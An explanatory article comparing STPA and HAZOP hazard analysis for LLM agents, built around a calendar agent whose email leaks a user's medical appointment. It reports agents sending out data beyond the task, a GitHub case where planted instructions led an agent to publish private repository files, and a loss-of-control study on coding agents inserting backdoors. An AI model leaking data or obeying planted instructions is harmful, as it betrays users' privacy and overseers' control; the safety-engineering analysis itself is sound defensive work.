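# Hazard analysis of LLM agents: STPA unsafe control actions compared with HAZOP deviations

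## What STPA and HAZOP are and how they explain accidents

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm before it goes into use. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes it in *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is one of several methods and came out of the British chemical industry in the 1960s. Another, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is based on a theory of accidents that Leveson published in 2004. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, University of York guidance on automated driving, Hawkins names HAZOP and STPA as the two methods that analysts of self-driving cars adopt most often. Analysts can also use both methods for LLM agents.

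### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop in which it chooses actions and reads their results. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it, the scaffold, does the rest. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at this step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
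2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an email tool with a recipient, a subject and a message.
3. The scaffold reads the tool call and executes it on a real mail server, database or computer. Some scaffolds first check the call against a list of permissions or wait for a person to approve it.
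4. The scaffold adds the result to the context, whether that is a set of database rows, an error message or a bare confirmation, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model produces a final reply or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The model has only its training and its context to go on. If a database returns an out-of-date address, the model uses it. If a stranger's email contains a sentence worded like an instruction, that sentence appears in the context alongside the real instructions. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but a scaffold may carry out a bad tool call immediately, and some calls, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

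The main reason to list hazards before deployment is that testing covers only the situations testers think of, and a list helps them think of more. Listing hazards early can also save money. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that many of today's safety problems lie in a system's requirements, which are very expensive to change late in development. By then, developers are under pressure to show that the design is safe rather than to look for ways it is not. The expense matters less for an agent than for a refinery, since a developer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon. The pressure is probably just as strong, because withdrawing a tool that customers already use is harder than never offering it.

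### Losses and hazards

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a leak of sensitive information, a damaged reputation or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings.

Their example is a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is a release of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths it causes. The plant's engineers control the release, but whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which they don't control. For an agent that sends email, the hazard might be that a message containing a customer's medical details goes to someone with no right to them, and the loss that those details become public. The designer can't control whether the recipient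 reads the message or passes it on.

Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state the designers want to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, "the agent can send email" is not a hazard.

The HAZOP standard uses "hazard" more loosely than STPA does, for any "source of potential harm", so a full tank of solvent is a hazard even while it sits undisturbed. Comparing the two methods requires a single meaning, and STPA's is more useful because it refers to a condition that designers can test for and prevent.

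### HAZOP: harm as deviation from intent

In 1963 a team of three at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, spent four months, three days a week, examining the design of a new phenol plant. They began by asking what alternatives there were to each design choice, and later switched to asking how each part of the plant might deviate from its design. Other teams at ICI refined this method, now called HAZOP, and Trevor Kletz, the company's safety adviser, wrote it up for a wider public. The current standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which replaced a first edition from 2001. The first HAZOP teams studied fluids moving through pipes, but the IEC now lists software among the method's uses.

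HAZOP's premise is that the designers know what each part of the system should do, and that harm comes when some part does otherwise. A node, which IEC calls a "part" and the process industry usually calls a "node", is a part of the system that the team examines separately. It can be a length of pipe, a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or a clause in a contract. The design intent is what the node is supposed to do or carry, within the range that the designer wants or specifies. A guide word is a standard prompt, such as "no", "more" or "other than", that the team combines with a property of the node to suggest a deviation. For example, combining "more" with "temperature" suggests that a pipe is too hot.

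A HAZOP study follows a fixed order. The study leader obtains an accurate and complete description of the design, and the system is split into nodes small enough for each to have a clear intent. A team of specialists from several disciplines states the design intent of the first node and lists its properties. The team applies every relevant guide word to every property and drops the combinations that make no sense. For each credible deviation, it identifies possible causes, consequences and existing protections, and a recorder writes them down. The team then moves to the next node. It may recommend changes, but redesigning the system is not its main job.

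HAZOP depends heavily on the description of the design intent, because the team measures everything against it. IEC places verifying that description outside the study, though the study leader should make sure it is accurate enough to proceed. IEC tells teams to consider foreseeable misuse and abnormal conditions, but acknowledges that most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal operation. If the design intent itself is dangerous, a system can follow it exactly, and the team will have no deviation to find.

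### STPA: harm as inadequate control

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) sets out a theory built around accidents of that kind. One of its examples, which Kletz reported in 1982, happened at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

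Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. On Leveson's account, the plant lacked a constraint requiring water to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. To enforce it, the software must always open the water valve first.

In Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep it safe. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem and borrows from cybernetics four things that any controller needs: a goal, a means of affecting the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state.

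STPA turns the theory into a procedure and takes its main terms from the control loop. A control structure is a diagram of a system's controllers, the actions they issue and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a program, a pilot or a management board. Its process model is its assumptions about what it controls, and its control algorithm is how it chooses actions based on that model and its goals.

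An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows why the process model has its own term. Operators were warming up reactors with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst, and gas built up. An automatic system designed to keep liquid out of the flare closed the outlet through which the gas could have escaped. Leveson points out in the 2026 paper that the protective devices worked as designed until the pressure destroyed the reactor.

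An STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts and stakeholders agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analysts draw the control structure.
3. They go through each control action and identify when it would lead to a hazard if a controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or kept it up for the wrong duration. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe action might not take effect.

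The standards for STPA are much newer than the one for HAZOP. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), first issued in 2022, advises on how to carry out the method. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) specifies what an analysis must contain. Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years working on the 2025 standard. That standard is relevant to agents because it expressly covers systems in which the controlled process is pure data, and it gives an online map as the example.

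### The same hazard reached both ways

Suppose a pump fills a tank with solvent through an inlet valve. A sensor measures the level every five minutes, and a controller closes the valve once the reading reaches 90 per cent. The hazard is solvent spilling over the top, and the loss is injury to a worker.

A HAZOP team might take the inlet line as a node. The line's design intent is to deliver solvent at a set rate until the tank is 90 per cent full, then stop. The team applies the guide word "more" to the quantity of solvent and gets the deviation "the line delivers too much". Possible causes are a valve jammed open or a sensor stuck at a low reading, and the consequence is an overflow. The team sees no other protection, so it recommends a separate switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full.

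An STPA analyst starts from the overflow and works back. The controller has a control action, "close the inlet valve", and not issuing it when the tank is nearly full leads to the hazard. The controller might not issue it because a stuck sensor has left its process model at 60 per cent, which is the cause the HAZOP team found. But the analyst also has to examine how the controller gets the level, and that leads to the five-minute interval between readings. With the original pump, the level rises 2 points in that interval, so a tank at 89 per cent reaches 91 and the valve closes. If the plant later installs a pump that adds 12 points in the same time, a tank at 89 per cent overflows before the next reading, even though no component has failed.

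A HAZOP team could also find the second cause, but less directly, because once the faster pump is part of the design, the faster flow is intended and is no longer a deviation. Applying "more level" to the tank would lead the team to the overflow, and someone would then have to think of the sampling interval. Leveson and Thomas, who created the rival method, STPA, go further and class HAZOP with methods that explain accidents as chains of events, each directly causing the next. This underrates a good team, whose members can suggest any cause that occurs to them. It is more defensible to say that guide words lead a team to deviations, but the team must rely on its own knowledge to trace them to a controller whose model of the tank is wrong.

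Both methods can be applied to real overfilling accidents. Leveson's list of causes for the Texas City refinery explosion includes level sensors and alarms that did not work, which are plain deviations. It also includes a control board that gave operators inaccurate information and a relief system that was not designed to handle a large release of liquid from an overfilled tower.

### What each method needs to know about a controller

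The tank's controller is easy to analyse because an engineer can read it. Its process model is one number, the last level reading, and its control algorithm is one rule. Larger programs are harder to analyse, but someone still named the variables that hold their process models and wrote the code for their algorithms. An analyst can study a human operator's training and displays, and ask what the operator thought was happening.

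An analyst cannot directly read how a language model chooses actions, because this is encoded in billions of numerical weights that were produced by training rather than written by a person. The analyst can read the context to see what information reached the model, but cannot reliably tell how the model interpreted it. This causes the most difficulty in STPA's fourth step, where the analyst uses the process model and the control algorithm to explain an unsafe action. Hawkins considers that step the most challenging in STPA even when the controller is a car's software.

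A HAZOP team can treat the model as a closed box and examine the text that goes in and the tool calls that come out, but it needs a design intent for each of those flows. "Close the valve at 90 per cent" is precise enough for the team to identify deviations, but "Answer the customer's email helpfully" may not be. A tool call can also be well formed and permitted but still wrong for reasons that lie outside the node being examined.

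STPA requires an account of the controller's assumptions about the world and how it makes decisions, while HAZOP requires a description of the controller's intended inputs and outputs. It is unclear how much of each method still applies when the controller is a language model, whose reasoning nobody can inspect and whose assumptions may be wrong.

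## Describing the agent as a control structure or as data-flow nodes

A small agent from the research literature is enough to show how an STPA control structure and a HAZOP list of nodes describe the same system differently, and what each leaves out.

### The calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools:

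- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

The job suits a language model because a conflict often has several reasonable solutions, and the people involved may need to negotiate by email.

In the example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to 1 p.m. the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move it to 3 p.m. The user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the medical appointment.

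The fault lies in a few words of the email. Nobody attacked the agent, and no tool malfunctioned. `list_events` returned all the details as designed, the user had approved the new time, and the colleagues needed to know about it. Doshi et al. point out that a second model screening outgoing mail might also miss those words if it fails to infer from the appointment's title that the matter is private. In STPA's terms, the hazard is that private details of an event reach someone who is not attending it, and the loss is the user's medical privacy.

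### The agent as a control structure

According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a control structure shows controllers, control actions, feedback, controlled processes, and any inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. Vertical position represents authority, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.

In the calendar agent's diagram, the calendar and the mailbox are at the bottom, as the controlled processes. The model is above them. Its control actions are the three tool calls, and it receives the tool results as feedback. The user and the developer are at the top, as two more controllers. The developer controls the model through standing instructions and the choice of tools. The user controls the model by editing the calendar and answering the model's questions, and gets feedback from its replies.

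The scaffold is harder to place. Leveson and Thomas leave actuators and sensors out of the first diagram and add them when they write loss scenarios. A scaffold that executes every call unchanged is an actuator, so the analyst can leave it out at first. But a scaffold that checks permissions or waits for approval makes decisions, so it belongs in the diagram as a controller between the model and the tools.

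An arrow in the diagram means only that someone can send an instruction, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the recipient will obey it. The arrow from the developer to the model is therefore correct even if the model sometimes ignores the developer's instructions.

STPA also distinguishes control from influence. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. Similarly, a sentence worded like an instruction in an outsider's meeting invitation is feedback, because the outsider has no authority over the agent. The diagram separates control and feedback by position, but the model receives both as text in a single context. The diagram records the authority the designers intended, so the analyst still has to examine whether the model's behaviour follows it.

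### The agent as data flows

A HAZOP team can describe the same agent by following the data. IEC advises using smaller nodes where the system is complex or the risk is high. It also suggests describing a node by its input and the input's source, the activity performed on the input, and the output and its destination.

The convenient places to divide an agent are where text enters or leaves the model. Dividing the calendar agent this way gives seven nodes: the user's request, three tool calls and three tool results. The request here includes both the calendar edit that starts the agent and the user's answer about moving the meeting.

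| Part of the agent | In the control structure | In the data-flow description |
|---|---|---|
| User | Controller above the model | Source of the request |
| Developer | Controller above the model | Absent, unless the team adds the standing instructions as a node |
| Model | Controller | Closed box between nodes |
| Scaffold | Actuator, or a controller if it can refuse calls | Channel that carries the data |
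| Tool call | Control action | Node |
| Tool result | Feedback | Node |
| Calendar and mailbox | Controlled processes | Destinations of calls and sources of results |

The data-flow description does not show who has authority over the agent. The user's request and an outsider's invitation both appear as text going to the model, with no indication that only the user's request should direct the agent. However, the data-flow description makes the team examine content more closely. In the control structure, the result of `list_events` is one arrow with a label such as "event details". In the data-flow description it is a node, and the team has to consider which events it contains, which details of each event, and how recent they are. The team finds the title of the medical appointment among those details, where it belongs, and can then check whether the `send_email` call wrongly includes it.

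### Counting the prompts

The two descriptions also require different amounts of work. For an agent with *n* tools, the STPA analyst considers four kinds of unsafe control action for each tool, which gives a table of 4*n* cells. The HAZOP team applies eleven guide words to each of 2*n* + 1 nodes, which gives 11(2*n* + 1) prompts. Seven of the guide words are basic ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"), and four concern time and order ("early", "late", "before" and "after").

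| | Formula | 3 tools | 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA cells | 4*n* | 12 | 80 |
| HAZOP prompts | 11(2*n* + 1) | 77 | 451 |
| Possible sequences of four tool calls | *n*⁴ | 81 | 160,000 |

The STPA figure assumes that the model is the only controller under analysis and that each tool is one control action. A full analysis also covers the user, the developer and any scaffold that can refuse calls. Each extra control action adds four cells, one for each kind of unsafe control action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, checks for all four kinds in the control actions of five controllers, including a language model, a layer of validators and an on-call engineer.

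The figure is also slightly too high. The fourth kind of unsafe control action, stopping too soon or continuing too long, applies only to continuous actions such as braking. If every tool call is a single event, like sending an email, the count falls to 3*n*, or 9 cells for the calendar agent. An analyst might also object to counting `list_events`, which only requests feedback and changes nothing.

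The HAZOP figure is based on applying each guide word once to each node. In practice, the team applies them to each property of a node. A `send_email` call has at least a recipient, a subject and a body, so it has at least 33 prompts instead of 11. Adding the developer's instructions and the agent's final reply as nodes would raise the calendar agent's total from 77 to 99. The team also drops combinations that make no sense, which lowers the total. For example, "reverse" has no clear meaning for a list of events. IEC acknowledges that the choice of properties is partly subjective, so two competent teams could arrive at different totals for the same agent.

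The number of prompts can also differ from the number of findings. In a partial example for an aircraft's automatic brakes, Leveson and Thomas fill four cells with six unsafe control actions, three of them in one cell. The totals are more useful for showing how the work grows than for predicting how long it will take. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of tools, and each new tool adds 4 STPA cells and 22 HAZOP prompts.

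The number of possible tool-call sequences grows much faster. If the model can call any of *n* tools at any step, including one it has just used, there are *n*ᵏ possible sequences of length *k*. Adding a fourth tool to the calendar agent would raise the number of possible four-call sequences from 81 to 256.

Neither method lists these sequences. STPA's prompts include actions given "out of order", and HAZOP's include "before" and "after", but these lead analysts to consider whether one action comes at the wrong point and do not generate the combinations. An STPA analyst can mention earlier actions when describing the context in which a call is unsafe, and a HAZOP team can trace a deviation back through earlier nodes, but in both cases someone has to think of the combination first.

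Doshi and colleagues argue that an agent's risks come less from single tool calls than from how calls combine. They cite a GitHub case in which planted instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading a private file and publishing to a public repository are each ordinary actions for a coding agent. To cover such combinations, they supplement their STPA-based analysis with a formal check that searches call sequences of limited length.

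### Fixed workflows and free planning

The number of possible sequences of steps depends on whether the model or the developer decides what comes next. When the model decides, execution is unpredictable, and the agent may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a workflow, in which the developer connects the steps in a fixed graph and the model works within them.

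A developer could build the calendar agent as a workflow. Ordinary code would call `list_events` and look for overlaps, the model would propose a new time, the scaffold would get the user's approval, and code would call `update_event`. The model would then write the email and code would send it. Three tools can be called in 27 different sequences of three calls, and this workflow permits only one of them.

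Fixing the order would not by itself prevent the leak, because the model still writes the email. But writing the email is now a separate step, so the developer can give the model only the details of Bob's meeting at that step. The model could not then reveal the medical appointment, because it would not be in the context.

An analyst can also inspect a fixed workflow before the agent runs. Chen and colleagues built a program, APSIS, that extracts the graph from a workflow's source code without running it. The graph contains the steps, the links that carry data or control between them, and any storage the steps share. APSIS also labels the parts with their behaviour, such as which inputs a step requires, and compares the labelled graph with twelve patterns of known bugs.

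Chen and colleagues identified 783 workflow bugs in 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks. About a quarter were visible in the shape of the graph. A bug of this kind ran up a $47,000 bill because one step analysed research and passed it to a second step for verification, the second step always passed it back, and no link led out of the loop.

The other three quarters depended on how individual steps behaved. In an example that ships with NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, several parallel steps wrote summaries to the same list. The graph looked correct, but the list had no rule for merging simultaneous entries, so one summary could overwrite another.

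Leveson and Thomas recommend recording each controller's responsibilities and process model alongside the control structure, and the proportions in the APSIS results suggest that this information matters more than the diagram of boxes and arrows. The proportions do not apply to agent hazards in general, because Chen and colleagues counted a report only if its cause lay in the workflow's wiring and left a trace in the graph. They excluded problems with the quality of the model's output.

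The test set for APSIS contained 135 buggy workflows from six frameworks, each paired with its corrected version. APSIS flagged 84 per cent of the buggy workflows (recall), and 91 per cent of the workflows it flagged were buggy (precision). With only its checks on the graph's shape, APSIS had a recall of 50 per cent. Three language models that reviewed the same workflows had recall of 77 to 88 per cent, but they wrongly flagged about half to two thirds of the corrected versions, compared with 8 per cent for APSIS. In active open-source projects, APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs, all of which the maintainers fixed or confirmed.

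APSIS would probably not catch the calendar leak, because none of its patterns concerns whether a message's content is private. A workflow that passes the whole calendar to the email-writing step can be well formed.

If the model planned freely, the graph would be little more than one model connected to three tools, which would leave even less to analyse. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in a graph designed for security audits. One layer holds what exists before the agent runs, such as the model, its prompts, its tools and its long-term memory. The other holds what forms during a run, including goals, context, decisions and actions. An auditor investigating an incident can have both layers, but someone analysing a free-planning agent before deployment has only the first and has to imagine what the second will contain.

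The line between workflows and free planning is not sharp, because even in a workflow the model's output may determine which branch runs next or when a loop ends. Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming that the model's output could select any branch the developer has provided.

### Which tools can pass data to which

For an agent that plans freely, an analyst can at least work out which tools could supply data to which others. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a call graph. Each tool function is a node, and a link from one function to another means that the model could use the output of the first as input to the second. The program first discards pairs of functions with incompatible data types. A language model then reads the descriptions of the functions in each remaining pair and discards pairs that make no sense.

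The program next lists every path from a function that returns user data to a function that sends data to a third party. The calendar agent would probably have two such paths, one directly from `list_events` to `send_email` and one through `update_event`. Both could carry the medical appointment into an email.

The reduction is much larger for bigger agents. One test agent, for software development, has 36 functions, which could make about 1.7 million sequences of four calls, but the program found 233 paths. An STPA analyst could review all 233 and treat each as a possible context for an unsafe control action, and a HAZOP team could follow each one as a chain of nodes.

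Lin and colleagues describe the graph as an over-approximation, meaning that it should contain every sensible combination of tools, including many that the model will never use. This suits hazard analysis because a missing path can conceal a hazard, while an unnecessary one only wastes some time. Across four test agents, however, the graphs missed 20 links, along with containing 301 correct links and 11 incorrect ones. The missed links usually involved dependencies or data formats that the tools' descriptions did not state explicitly. The program also ignores paths that return to a function already used, although a real agent might well read the calendar again after changing it.

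The paths it did find were often hazardous. Lin and colleagues tested 608 of them with about five prompts each. They built the agents from real tools, filled them with simulated personal data and ran them on GPT-5.1. On 347 paths (57 per cent), the agent sent out data that the user had not asked it to send and the task did not require, which is the same kind of fault as the calendar leak.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

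A call graph is only as complete as its list of tools, and Lin and colleagues note that it may need frequent rechecking if tools change while the agent is in use. Control structures and data-flow descriptions can also be incomplete, but their omissions show up differently.

In a control structure, the usual signs are a missing controller or a missing feedback path. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can give conflicting commands to the same process. The calendar agent has both problems. It can send email but has no tool for reading replies, so it won't receive Bob's answer if he writes back that 3 p.m. is impossible. In the example conversation, the user approves the new time but does not see the email before the agent sends it. If Bob has a similar agent, that agent may move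 the meeting again. It would then be a second controller of the same event, and a diagram of one user's agent would omit it.

Mislabelling an arrow matters less than leaving out a controller. If an analyst draws a control action as feedback, the search for unsafe control actions will skip it, but the analyst will consider the same problem later, when looking at missing or delayed feedback. If a controller is missing from the diagram, so are its arrows, and the analyst has nothing to reconsider. Analysts can start with an incomplete diagram, as long as it has at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and add to it as they find gaps.

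In a data-flow description, a node whose intent nobody can state is a sign of a badly drawn boundary. If the team treats the whole context as one node, for example, its intent would be something like "everything the model needs and nothing else", which is too vague to compare with any particular context. Splitting the context by source solves this, because the team can say what the result of `list_events` should contain. A missing node is harder to notice, but one clue is a tool call containing information that none of the listed nodes could have supplied.

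Splitting a tool call into its command, arguments and output does not always make its intent clearer. A general-purpose agent may have a tool that runs any command on a computer. The intent of a call to that tool is vague because the agent's job is broad, and examining the parts separately doesn't change that. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow, task-specific agents because precise safety requirements are harder to write for an agent with a wider scope.

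## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

With a control structure to work from, the analyst takes the control actions one at a time and looks for circumstances in which each would lead to a hazard. Few actions are unsafe in every circumstance, because engineers would leave such an action out of the design. Braking is safe during landing and dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas therefore write an unsafe control action (UCA) as a sentence with five parts, such as:

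> The model provides `send_email` when the text reveals an event that the recipient does not attend [H-1].

The source is the model, the type is "provides", the control action is `send_email`, and the context is everything from "when" onwards. The label in brackets links the sentence to a hazard. The other three types are not providing the action, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for the wrong duration.

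The analyst assumes the worst case and ignores any safeguard that might catch the mistake, so the example above stays on the list of unsafe control actions even if a filter checks outgoing mail. Leveson and Thomas reason that nobody would deliberately design a controller to act unsafely just because a backup exists.

They also describe the four types as provably complete, though open to subdivision. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, uses seven types and separates an action provided incorrectly from one provided when it is not needed. The checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) has six items, including "incorrect". The original four types already cover these cases, but the finer divisions make it easier for the analyst to notice that a necessary action can have the wrong content, which matters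 for an agent that writes emails.

### The calendar agent's twelve cells

Doshi and colleagues derive an agent's losses from what its stakeholders value. The calendar agent's user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Attendees value prompt news, so a delay is a loss. The agent could also reschedule an important meeting or overwrite an event. Three hazards cover these cases:

- **H-1:** Private details of an event reach someone who is not attending it.
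- **H-2:** An attendee has the wrong time for an event.
- **H-3:** The calendar shows a time that the user has not agreed to, or a clash that nobody is resolving.

The model is the source of every UCA in this table.

| Tool call | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | UCA-1: after the user adds an event that overlaps another [H-3] | UCA-2: when the calendar holds private details that the task does not require [H-1] | UCA-3: only after moving an event into an occupied slot [H-3] | Empty |
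| `update_event` | UCA-4: when the user has agreed to move an event [H-3] | UCA-5: when the user has not agreed to the new time [H-3]<br>UCA-6: when the new description contains a private detail and other people can see it [H-1] | UCA-7: after the clashing events have begun [H-3] | Empty |
| `send_email` | UCA-8: when an attendee does not know that an event has moved [H-2] | UCA-9: when the text reveals an event that the recipient does not attend [H-1]<br>UCA-10: when the text gives an attendee the wrong time [H-2]<br>Not hazardous: when the attendee already has the same correct news | UCA-11: before `update_event` has succeeded [H-2] | Empty |

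The last column is empty, as expected for single calls. The other nine cells hold eleven UCAs and one entry that is not hazardous, a second copy of a correct email, which is a nuisance that none of the three hazards covers. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) treats train doors that stay shut at a routine stop as not hazardous for the same reason, though they would be if the list of hazards included inconvenience to passengers.

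Software can ensure that nobody skips a cell. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses ordinary code to create a cell for every combination of controller, action and type, and a language model then fills them in. An engineer still has to judge whether the entries are right.

### Making the context systematic

The entries in the table came from thinking of examples, so the table may have gaps. Thomas offers a more systematic procedure, which describes each UCA by its source, type, control action and context, written (*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*). *T* is either provided or not provided, and the analyst considers timing afterwards. *C* is a combination of values of variables derived from the hazards. A program can list every combination, so the engineers only have to remove the harmless ones. However, the list is complete only for the chosen variables, and if the analyst forgets one, every context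 that depends on it will be missing.

For `send_email`, the hazards suggest three yes/no variables:

- **Attendee:** does the recipient attend the event that the email is about?
- **Private detail:** does the text reveal anything about an event that the recipient does not attend, without the user's agreement?
- **Changed:** has someone else changed the event since the agent last read it?

Suppose the agent has just moved an event and has not yet told the recipient. Three binary variables give 2³ = 8 contexts. In each context, the model can send or withhold the email, which makes 16 rows. The table below shows them in pairs.

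| Attendee | Private detail | Changed | Sending | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Safe | H-2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | H-2 | H-2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | H-1 | H-2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | H-1, H-2 | H-2 |
| No | No | No | Safe | Safe |
| No | No | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | H-1 | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | H-1 | Safe |

Nine of the sixteen rows are hazardous. The medical leak is the row where the recipient is an attendee, the email contains a private detail, and there is no change. Bob attends the work meeting but not the appointment that the email mentions. When the recipient is a non-attendee and the email contains a private detail, the agent might have picked the wrong address from the user's contacts. Withholding the email is safe in that case because a non-attendee doesn't need the news.

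Suppose Bob's agent moves the meeting to 4 p.m. while the user's agent is writing an email telling him it is at 3 p.m. The recipient is an attendee, the text is clean and the event has changed. Sending the email gives Bob the wrong time, but withholding it could leave Bob or another attendee expecting the meeting at noon, the original time.

Thomas tests for such conflicts by defining *R* as the set of contexts in which the controller must act. A context must be outside *R* if acting in it leads to a hazard, and inside *R* if not acting leads to one. When both lead to hazards, no *R* is safe, and the design or its requirements need to change. A program can detect the conflict, but engineers have to resolve it. Thomas gives the example of a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors risks injury and keeping them shut traps the passengers. One solution is to let passengers escape to the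 next carriage.

The calendar agent has three conflicts of this sort, all involving attendees. The remedy for a changed event is to read the calendar again before writing, which turns "changed" back to "no". A conflict caused by a private detail is less serious because the model can write a different email. This conflict appears only because "private detail" describes the action rather than the state of the world. An email the model never sends has no text, so the verdicts on withholding cannot depend on this variable. Leveson and Thomas allow an action's parameters to be part of the context, but the analyst should then expect some false conflicts.

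The number of rows in the table doubles with each new yes/no variable, so ten variables would give 2,048 rows for one tool. Analysts can shrink the table by merging rows in which a variable makes no difference. Thomas does this for the train doors, fitting eight combinations on four lines.

Thomas also points out that a controller can act safely only if it has the values of these variables. The model can get the attendees from the calendar, assuming `list_events` returns them. It can detect that an event has changed only by reading the calendar again, and it has to judge for itself whether a phrase is private.

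### Turning two rows into constraints

To derive a safety constraint, the analyst inverts a UCA. The medical leak gives:

> The model must not call `send_email` when the text reveals an event that the recipient does not attend, unless the user has agreed to share it.

Withholding an email from an attendee, when the text is clean and the event has not changed, gives:

> After moving an event, the model must email every attendee within *t* minutes.

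Leveson and Thomas leave such times "to be determined" until engineers can set them.

Doshi and colleagues arrive at two similar rules. Their rules also make anything derived from a private detail at least as private as the original, so "a medical matter" would be private too. They want software outside the model to enforce the rules by checking every call before it runs.

Their second rule requires each `update_event` to be "directly followed" by an email to every attendee. Taken literally, this would forbid the agent from rereading the calendar before sending the email, which is the remedy when an event has changed. They also suggest, as a cautious option, blocking `send_email` after any call to `list_events`. The agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so adopting both rules would make it impossible to notify anyone. A developer can find such contradictions early by using a context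 table.

The privacy constraint is harder to enforce than the notification constraint. Software can count emails and compare addresses with an attendee list, but it cannot reliably recognise a private detail in ordinary prose. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their data, so that software can block data marked private from reaching tools that write externally. In their formal model, the checker quickly found leaks when these policies were absent. Once the policies were added, it found no leaks and harmless sequences remained possible, though this result depends on correct labels.

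### Free text in a control action

A brake command has an amount and sometimes a direction, and Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider commands that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction. An email's body has neither. It might contain a private detail, a wrong time, an insult, a promise that the user never made or an instruction that misleads Bob's agent. All of these belong in the same cell, the one for providing `send_email`. The four types are still complete, but most of the hazards here fall under one type, which doesn't help the analyst think of them.

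*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It examines a coding agent that an AI company uses internally and lists four UCAs for the model's action "write code". One is failing to write code after a valid instruction, and two concern timing. The fourth covers code with "security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content", which includes most of what people fear from such an agent.

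Enforcement has the same limit. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a gate between the model and its tools that tracks which actions have occurred and which approvals are still unused. The gate can stop an agent from deploying software before a person approves the release, no matter how persuasive the planted instruction is. As Gu and Zhu acknowledge, checking the order of actions does not stop a permitted call from leaking a secret in its arguments, which is how the calendar leak happens.

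One remedy is to split `send_email` by purpose into "tell an attendee the new time" and "ask an attendee for a suitable time". The scaffold could fill in a template for the first, so that the email could not include a medical detail. This would make the system less flexible, and flexibility was the reason for using a language model.

Another remedy is to turn properties of the text into context variables, as with "private detail" above, but someone still has to think of the property. The context table exposed the leak only because H-1 already covered privacy, and H-1 came from considering what the user values. For free text, much of the discovery therefore happens when the analyst lists losses and hazards, before searching for UCAs.

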